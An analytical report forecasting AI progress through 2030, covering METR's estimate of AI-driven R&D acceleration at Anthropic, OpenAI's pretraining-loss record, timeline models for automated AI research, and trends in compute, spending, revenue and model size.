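METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, defines effective compute precisely in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). The gain from an earlier model to a later one is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's methods, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. A later model that used twice the compute, with methods twice as efficient, therefore counts as a fourfold gain.

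Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, each year brings two years' worth of efficiency gains, a factor of nine, and effective compute grows 45-fold. After three years, it is 27 times what the trend implies. The trend would take ln 27 ÷ ln 15 ≈ 1.2 years to grow that much, so the models would be about 1.2 years ahead.

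| Pace of algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute a year | Excess over trend after three years | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15× | None | None |
| 1.5 times as fast | 26× | 5× | 0.6 years |
| Twice as fast | 45× | 27× | 1.2 years |
| 3 times as fast | 135× | 730× | 2.4 years |
| 3.5 times as fast | 234× | 3,800× | 3.0 years |

If methods normally improve sixfold a year, the higher of the earlier estimates, a doubling puts the models about 1.6 years ahead instead of 1.2.

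Training compute stays on its old trend in every row. A forecast that the largest training run of 2030 will use about 10²⁹ FLOP could therefore be right even if a forecast of the resulting model's abilities is too low by years of progress. A faster search for methods could also offset most of a slowdown in compute growth. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, as Nesov expects once spending levels off, and methods improved ninefold a year, effective compute would still grow 12.6-fold a year, not far below the old 15-fold.

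### Twice the earlier pace at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR looked for such a speed-up inside Anthropic. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with staff. In exchange, Anthropic could remove anything it wanted from the public version.

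METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

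The main measurement behind this case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that share very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

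Doubling the overall pace is a bigger change than the doubling in the worked example, where only methods sped up. If compute grows as before and the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, methods must be improving about 3.5 times as fast for the overall pace to double, as in the last row of the table. At double the overall pace, Anthropic's models would reach in 2030 the level that the old trend implies for 2033. At 1.3 times the old pace, they would be about 11 months ahead of the trend after three years, and at 3 times, six years ahead. These leads assume no further acceleration.

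Several things weaken the estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving faster on those than on other useful tasks. METR also thought that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to normal. The estimate also relies on three unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* dates their training runs to between July and October 2026. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. A critic looking only at public releases can still argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

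Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say exactly how much. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions that METR's staff also had some disagreements among themselves.

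Even so, this is better evidence than earlier forecasters had. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during 2026. The bottom of METR's range is compatible with that forecast. If progress were 1.3 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

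Later in November, a second company, OpenAI, provided evidence when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its internal record of pretraining loss. OpenAI measures this loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving well-known open problems in mathematics about 0.76. These losses are equivalent to choosing among 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens, a measure called perplexity. The decline was very uneven. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The loss then fell quickly, starting with GPT-5.3.

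Scaling laws predict that when compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss that training can remove shrinks by a constant proportion, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. In 2026 the loss instead fell faster, in what OpenAI calls a steep acceleration.

The acceleration looks steeper because the trend before it was so flat. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI made most of its progress in post-training and in teaching models to reason at length before answering, neither of which lowers pretraining loss. Models improved a great deal in those years, so the record of pretraining loss exaggerates both the pause and the acceleration that followed.

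The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. OpenAI concedes that its sample is small. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could also distort the curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if the new one cuts the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token rises. An uncorrected switch could have hidden real progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the drop that began with GPT-5.3 unless the tokenizer changed again. thezvi thinks the curve's shape could be an artefact but doubts that it is.

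Even if the acceleration is real, its cause is uncertain. Pachocki credits the 2026 drop mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. The record is therefore good evidence that progress can run ahead of a fitted line, but much weaker evidence for Kokotajlo's feedback. The cause matters because gains from feedback should keep growing, while gains from research that began years ago may come in a burst and then stop.

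Pachocki expects automation to matter more soon. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when an upgrade suddenly led to many solutions. Pretraining research depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but its researchers have also overlooked simple ideas for years. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries there is conceivable as soon as 2027. This is an analogy, and he gives no rate that a forecaster could extrapolate.

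### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, has gone furthest in putting dates on the feedback. In its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI advances from writing all of a company's code to superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that by early 2026 real progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%.

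The group now makes its forecasts with a computer simulation, the AI Futures Model. The forecasters estimate how much effective compute a given milestone needs, and the model calculates when a leading company will reach it, allowing for AI's help along the way. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI so capable that the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

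The hard part is deciding how much effective compute a milestone needs. The model first used time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. But nobody knows what length of task corresponds to replacing a company's programmers, or whether any length does. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, came to prefer uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. If programmers now work twice as fast, the excess is 1. After three doublings it is 8, so they work nine times as fast.

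Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%, and he was the most bullish of the group.

METR's study of Anthropic changed these views more than any other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that if the pace of progress had doubled and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times (on a logarithmic scale, 2^0.8 is 1.74). That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

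| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgement of what is worth trying | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up that each point on the Epoch index brings | July or December 2027 |
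| Apply a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

All six forecasters now think the milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Such AI would be well beyond GPT2030++, the stronger system that Steinhardt forecast in 2023 with a median date of 2035.

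The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend recent measurements of AI's effect on research, largely at Anthropic, and an error in those measurements would move several dates at once. The earliest date comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of it gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. Such a surprising result is a reason to doubt the model and to question whether the speed-up is as large as METR's central estimate. When the forecasters also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later. They call their analysis of where the model went wrong highly preliminary.

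Other models give later dates. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR described a simplified version with eight parameters, which predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032. It is one of METR's *Notes*, which are less polished research updates, and it predates the study of Anthropic.

The technology writer Naam objects to the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extensions of METR's time horizons implied. He argues that benchmarks contain tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier. His evidence does not directly contradict METR's finding, because Anthropic has not released comparable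 data and METR limited its claim to well-specified tasks. But the forecasts depend on AI getting better at all of AI research, including the untidy parts, and Naam's evidence is more relevant to those parts than a benchmark index is.

### Why twelve times faster staff do not mean twelve times faster progress

The simple formula bases s, the research speed-up, only on how good the models are, but s also depends on how much computing power researchers have for experiments. A model that writes the code for a hundred experiments in a day saves little time if the company has the chips to run only ten.

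Anthropic's figures show that a company's progress speeds up by much less than its individual contributors' output. Its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and their output follows a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula, this multiplies their total output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Alternative formulas also give a multiple above 2. These estimates assume that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

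Progress probably speeds up by less than researchers do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that help equivalent to staff doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. That fits a rule in which the speed-up in progress equals the staff's speed-up to the power of 0.4. By this rule, researchers working 2.8 times as fast would make progress 1.5 times as fast. Staff who answered informal polls in October 2026 thought they were about 12 times as productive with Anthropic's best internal model, which would imply progress 2.7 times as fast. METR's 1.7 lies between the two, although METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed does not carry over to the whole company.

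Conversely, a speed-up of 1.7 implies that staff are effectively almost four times as fast. The Redwood author thought this very unlikely at the time, and said that believing it would cut the median wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3.

An exponent of 0.4 also means that each doubling of staff speed makes progress only 1.3 times as fast if computing power for experiments stays the same. If growth in compute slows, as some forecasters in the previous section expect, there will be fewer chips for experiments too, and better methods will make up for less of the slowdown than the 12.6-fold figure suggests.

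Research is also hard to divide among many workers. Researchers choose many experiments based on earlier results, so extra workers wait, duplicate each other's work or try weaker ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that having N times as many workers helps only as much as making the original workers N^0.4 times as fast. A company that added enough copies to have 125 times as many workers would then gain about as much as if its original workers became seven times as fast. Steinhardt's method of trading many ordinary copies for one much faster copy partly solves this problem, but it doesn't shorten the experiments. A training run that takes two months still holds up the research that depends on its result for two months.

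METR looked for such limits at Anthropic in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of one that would stop progress in the following 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic removed the supporting analysis from the public version.

Tests of AI working without people suggest that the feedback was still weak in mid-2026. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, and 82 improvements have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, on each 1% gain. It then set six AI models to work alone on an already highly optimized version, with up to $10,000 for each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*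 reports that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Even the best model was better value than a person only for budgets below about $3,300.

That is consistent with Anthropic staff telling METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and rarely by contributing on its own. The gains were small, but they came from the newer models in the test, and developers have since released stronger ones.

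## Are money, chips and power growing as projected?

Figures on money and hardware can help to show whether current trends are holding or growth is slowing, but they are of little use for judging whether progress will run ahead of the trend. If the trends hold, training compute should keep growing four- to fivefold a year, and investment and revenue about threefold. Spending should level off if growth slows.

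### The largest runs are now mostly guesses

Training compute has become the hardest of these quantities to check. Epoch AI still estimates that it is growing fivefold a year, with a rise of about 10,000-fold since 2020 among the five largest language models. But Epoch AI notes in a footnote to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that it has limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

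When developers don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, researchers estimate it from indirect evidence. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and from this Epoch AI estimated that training took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The top of that range is nine times the bottom, a difference equal to 16 months of growth at fivefold a year. Epoch AI based its estimate for Claude Opus 4 on the probable size of an earlier, smaller model, and labels the result speculative.

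This means outsiders can no longer check some older projections. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

A company's final training runs can also get smaller while its total compute grows. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, yet Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development (R&D) would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at the final runs would have wrongly concluded that scaling had stopped.

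### What a lab does with its chips

Labs divide their compute between inference for customers, experiments and final training runs. Experiments include small trial runs, generating synthetic data and training models that are never released. Forecasts for 2030 usually concern the final run, which takes a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures were 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that published accounts when they went public.

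OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic puts a larger share into R&D. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Both companies' inference shares are below the 60% to 80% that other reports suggest, so a lab may have more compute available for a very large training run than those reports imply. But Anthropic has more demand from customers than it can serve, so using compute for R&D leaves some of that demand unmet.

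These shares allow a rough check on the training trend. OpenAI had about 390,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected roughly another fourfold rise that year. The table assumes steady growth within each year, an even split between R&D and inference, and final runs that use a tenth of R&D compute. It also assumes that chips run at 40% of their top speed, which is about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second.

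| Step | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's average compute (H100-equivalents) | 900,000 | 3.8 million |
| Half of that, for R&D | 450,000 | 1.9 million |
| A tenth of R&D, for final runs | 45,000 | 190,000 |
| FLOP available for final runs over the year | 5.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Fivefold growth from Grok 4, at mid-year | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |

The last two rows agree more closely than their assumptions justify. At 25% of top speed, nearer to what Denain and Wu assume, the 2026 budget falls to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and with MiniMax's share for final runs it more than doubles. One model would also have to use the whole year's allowance, but OpenAI releases several. Still, these figures are compatible with the trend having continued. If the shares stay fixed, the largest run grows only as fast as the lab's total compute, about fourfold a year, so labs would have to give final runs a growing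 share to sustain fivefold growth.

### Room to outgrow the world's supply

By Epoch AI's median estimates, the five labs with the most compute had a total of about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. The ranges around these estimates are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

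Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, but installing chips takes time. If chips start running three months after sale, 16 million were running and the five labs used 38% of them. If the delay is six months, 12 million were running and the labs used 51%. Epoch AI concludes that the labs probably used less than half. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend videos and advertisements.

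The leading labs can therefore grow faster than the total for a while. OpenAI and Anthropic together held about 15% to 20% of working chips. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years, by the middle of 2028, and reaches about 80% by the end of 2030. Google and Meta want the same chips, so this faster growth would have to end sooner.

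Once the labs can no longer grow faster than the rest of the industry, the whole industry will have to grow fourfold for the labs to do so. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Chips, sites and power

The supply of chips is on the projected path or slightly above it. By Epoch AI's measure, the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. From 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the stock would reach 560 million at the end of 2029 if it grew 2.3-fold a year, or 780 million if it grew 2.5-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 projection for 2030 was 600 million. Sales can also jump. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in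 the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second, according to a summary on Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

When computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips rises about 1.7-fold a year, because the chips also improve. If spending stayed flat, computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

Individual sites are growing more slowly than training compute. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million by January 2028, which means the largest site would grow 2.1-fold a year. If Meta used all of those chips for a two-month run at 40% of their top speed, it would get about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 3.8 × 10²⁷ a month. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach a similar rate by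 the end of 2027, with over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, or roughly 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A training run that continues the trend from Grok 4 would use 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start of 2028 if compute grows fourfold a year, or 2.8 × 10²⁸ if it grows fivefold. A developer would need two to four sites of Hyperion's size, or four to seven months of training at one. Doing more of the arithmetic at lower precision would also help, but a two-month run at a single site will probably fall below the trend after 2027.

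A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical up-front cost at $38 billion. This build time supports the lead times used in the argument that growth will slow.

Shortages are appearing in several places:

- Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reported.
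- High-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63% by Epoch AI's estimate of May 2026.
- The price of renting a chip for an hour had risen about 30% in 2026 by May.
- Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

Newer chips run models well enough that a lab can serve its users with fewer chips than the growth in raw computing power implies. Epoch AI calculates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

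OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth will slow to about 2.5-fold a year, still faster than the 2.1-fold trend for the largest training runs. Grid connections are a separate problem. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users such as data centres, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The order is evidence of a queue for connections, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is.

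### Who is paying

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion, up from at least $640 billion in January. The four spent about $250 billion in 2024, so their spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as spending on chips. Forecasts of this spending have been close, at least over short periods. Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and measured the actual total at $156.1 billion.

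Companies plan to spend even more in 2027. Epoch AI expects the large technology companies to spend over $1 trillion. SpaceX plans to increase its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for its Colossus sites, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

The companies' businesses no longer generate enough cash to cover their capital spending. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, added up the first nine months of 2026 for those four and Oracle. Their businesses generated a record $542.9 billion, up 29%, but capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion. This left negative free cash flow (cash from the business minus capital spending) of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. It was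 the first deficit in records that start in 2011. The companies cut share buybacks by 83%, and Amazon took on $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter.

If the companies' cash generation grows 29% again in 2027, they will have about $930 billion. With capital spending of $1 trillion, they would need to raise about $70 billion elsewhere. A Chinese business report, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), gives an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, which would increase the gap to about $370 billion. It also cites the rating agency S&P Global, which expects free cash flow to stay negative in 2026 and 2027 and says it may not recover until 2029. Companies this profitable can borrow for years, but the pace of spending now depends on lenders and shareholders. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost over 12% of its market value in a day after it reported its results.

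### Compute bills and revenue at the labs

Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. The 2025 projection was for investment in the largest training cluster to grow about threefold a year, so the labs' budgets are keeping pace with it.

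Anthropic has also promised to spend money that it has not yet earned. It disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for compute (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). About $70 billion of this is due within 12 months, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*). It cannot simply cancel most of its largest contracts, but from early 2027 it can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice.

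These contracts suggest that investors will pay for an expansion before seeing what the last one earned. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When it announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualized revenue was under $9 billion, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of loans to that plan. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. But the loans depend heavily on suppliers. Broadcom guaranteed most of a $34.5 billion package, and lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the riskiest part, which had no guarantee. If Anthropic could not pay, companies that sell it chips would share the loss.

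Revenue is ahead of the projection. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). The projected threefold growth would have taken it to $90 billion by the end of December. Anthropic's figure is somewhat inflated compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own cut.

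However, growth has slowed within the year. Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, when it reached $17 billion. A rise of 47% every quarter would still be 4.6-fold a year, but another slowdown of that size would put growth below the threefold trend. Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The operating loss of $567 million includes a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The fall in adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15% is more worrying, because Anthropic blames it largely on expensive short-term compute. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for its coding tools is nearing saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to meet its commitments.

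Even so, the growth so far weakens Nesov's argument that companies could not pay for a $770 billion training system in 2030. If the two labs' revenue merely doubles each year from August 2026, it will reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2029. Doubling each year from 2024 would have produced only about $200 billion.

### Readings to watch in 2027 and 2028

The "slows" column for training runs assumes that they grow 2.5-fold a year from Grok 4, the rate at which chip sales are growing. The two revenue columns assume that revenue triples or doubles.

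| Figure | What 2026 favours | Reading if trends hold | Reading if growth slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | Holds, weakly, because nobody outside can measure it | 1.6–2.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027; 6 × 10²⁸ to 1.4 × 10²⁹ at the end of 2028 | About 5 × 10²⁷, then 1.2 × 10²⁸ |
| Computing power sold | Holds | Still growing about 2.5-fold a year | Growth falls towards 1.5-fold |
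| Capital spending of the four firms | Holds | About $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $2.1 trillion in 2028 | Levels off near $1 trillion |
| Free cash flow | Slows | Deficits shrink as revenue arrives | Deficits widen and companies cut their plans |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Holds, or runs ahead | Over $300 billion by August 2027 and $900 billion a year later | About $200 billion, then $400 billion |
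| Largest single site | Slows | Developers train one model across several sites | Runs stay within one site |

The 2028 figures will be more informative than those for 2027. Companies have already ordered much of the capacity that will start work in 2027, so spending and chip sales could look strong that year even if investors have lost confidence. Gigawatt sites take about two years to build, so the earliest sign of a slowdown would be a fall during 2027 in new contracts for 2029, or Anthropic using its option to leave the SpaceXAI deal without replacing the chips.

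## Model size and training data

A developer can spend the same training compute on a larger model or on more data, so a compute forecast alone doesn't determine how large the models of 2030 will be. In 2023, Steinhardt used the square-root rule to estimate their size. The rule gives about 9 trillion parameters at the 10²⁸ FLOP he projected, 29 trillion at the 10²⁹ FLOP that Epoch AI projects, and 76 trillion if training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4.

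The Metaculus forecast of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ parameters, which Steinhardt set aside in *What will GPT 2030 look like*, would take 7.5 × 10³² FLOP under the same rule, about 1,000 times what even the fivefold trend would supply. The forecast looks less strange when compared with past growth in model size. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters, and GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts GPT-4, released two years and nine months after GPT-3, at 1.8 trillion. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was thus 2.3-fold a year, which would lead to about 550 trillion parameters by 2030, and growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3 was much faster.

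### Sizes since GPT-4

According to *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026), a summary of analysis by the market-research firm Omdia, the largest models grew more than 100-fold between 2019 and 2021 and have grown only about 5% a year since. Over five years, 5% annual growth adds up to 28%, while training compute growing fivefold a year would have risen about 3,000-fold.

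The 5% figure is uncertain because most leading developers don't publish the sizes of their models and because it depends on which models are counted. Including BaGuaLu, the 174-trillion-parameter model that Steinhardt dismissed as not state of the art, would change the estimate from slow growth to a steep decline.

Outsiders can estimate a model's undisclosed size from its speed and price. In late 2024, OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at 55 tokens a second at most and cost $30. Erdil calculated that a model as large as GPT-4 could not comfortably run as fast as GPT-4o on the chips of the time. He estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, a ninth of GPT-4's size, but thought this could be off by a factor of two. His rougher guess for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 400 billion.

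Another way to estimate a model's size is to measure how much it knows. A model can't work out the founding year of an obscure university by reasoning, so it has to store it, and each parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual information. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models of known size on 1,400 factual questions and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Estimating size from scores in this way gives about 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion.

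Even that range may be too narrow. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence re-ran the analysis and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, which raised small models' scores and inflated the estimates for large ones. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Fixing both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to 1.5 trillion. Li has since stopped penalizing wrong answers and removed 89 questions, which produced the 4.7 trillion estimate. The method also underestimates models that often decline to answer, which is probably why it gives Claude Opus 4.8 only 236 billion parameters.

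Several Chinese developers do publish sizes, and their models are growing again. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reported in June that falling costs and investor interest were pushing them towards very large models. In July, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within days, Alibaba previewed the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Both announcements came after Omdia's May analysis.

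If Li's central estimate for GPT-5.5 is right, the largest well-known models have grown about 36% a year since GPT-4. Under the square-root rule, they would grow 2.2-fold a year if compute grew fivefold a year. The table projects model sizes under the different rates and rules.

| Basis for the forecast | Parameters at the start of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Omdia's 5% a year, starting from Kimi K3 | 3.3 trillion |
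| Square-root rule at Steinhardt's 10²⁸ FLOP | 9 trillion |
| Pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, on Li's central estimate | 15 trillion |
| Square-root rule at Epoch AI's 10²⁹ FLOP | 29 trillion |
| Square-root rule with fivefold growth from Grok 4 | 76 trillion |
| Pace from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 550 trillion |
| Metaculus in 2023 | 2,500 trillion |

Steinhardt's figure is near the recent pace partly by luck, because two errors roughly cancel. He assumed much slower growth in compute than Epoch AI has measured, and a larger model for a given amount of compute than developers have chosen to build.

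### Why compute grew and models did not

Erdil's main explanation is demand. After ChatGPT, AI companies had far more users than planned, so they cut the cost of each answer by training smaller models on more text than the recipe recommends. Llama 2 and Llama 3 both include a 70-billion-parameter model, but Meta trained the newer one on 15 trillion tokens, which is over 200 per parameter instead of the recommended 20. Using ten times the recommended ratio makes a model about 3.2 times smaller for the same training compute. Companies also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

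Reasoning models strengthened the incentive to make models faster and cheaper to run. If a model writes ten reasoning tokens for each token the user sees, its speed and running cost matter ten times as much.

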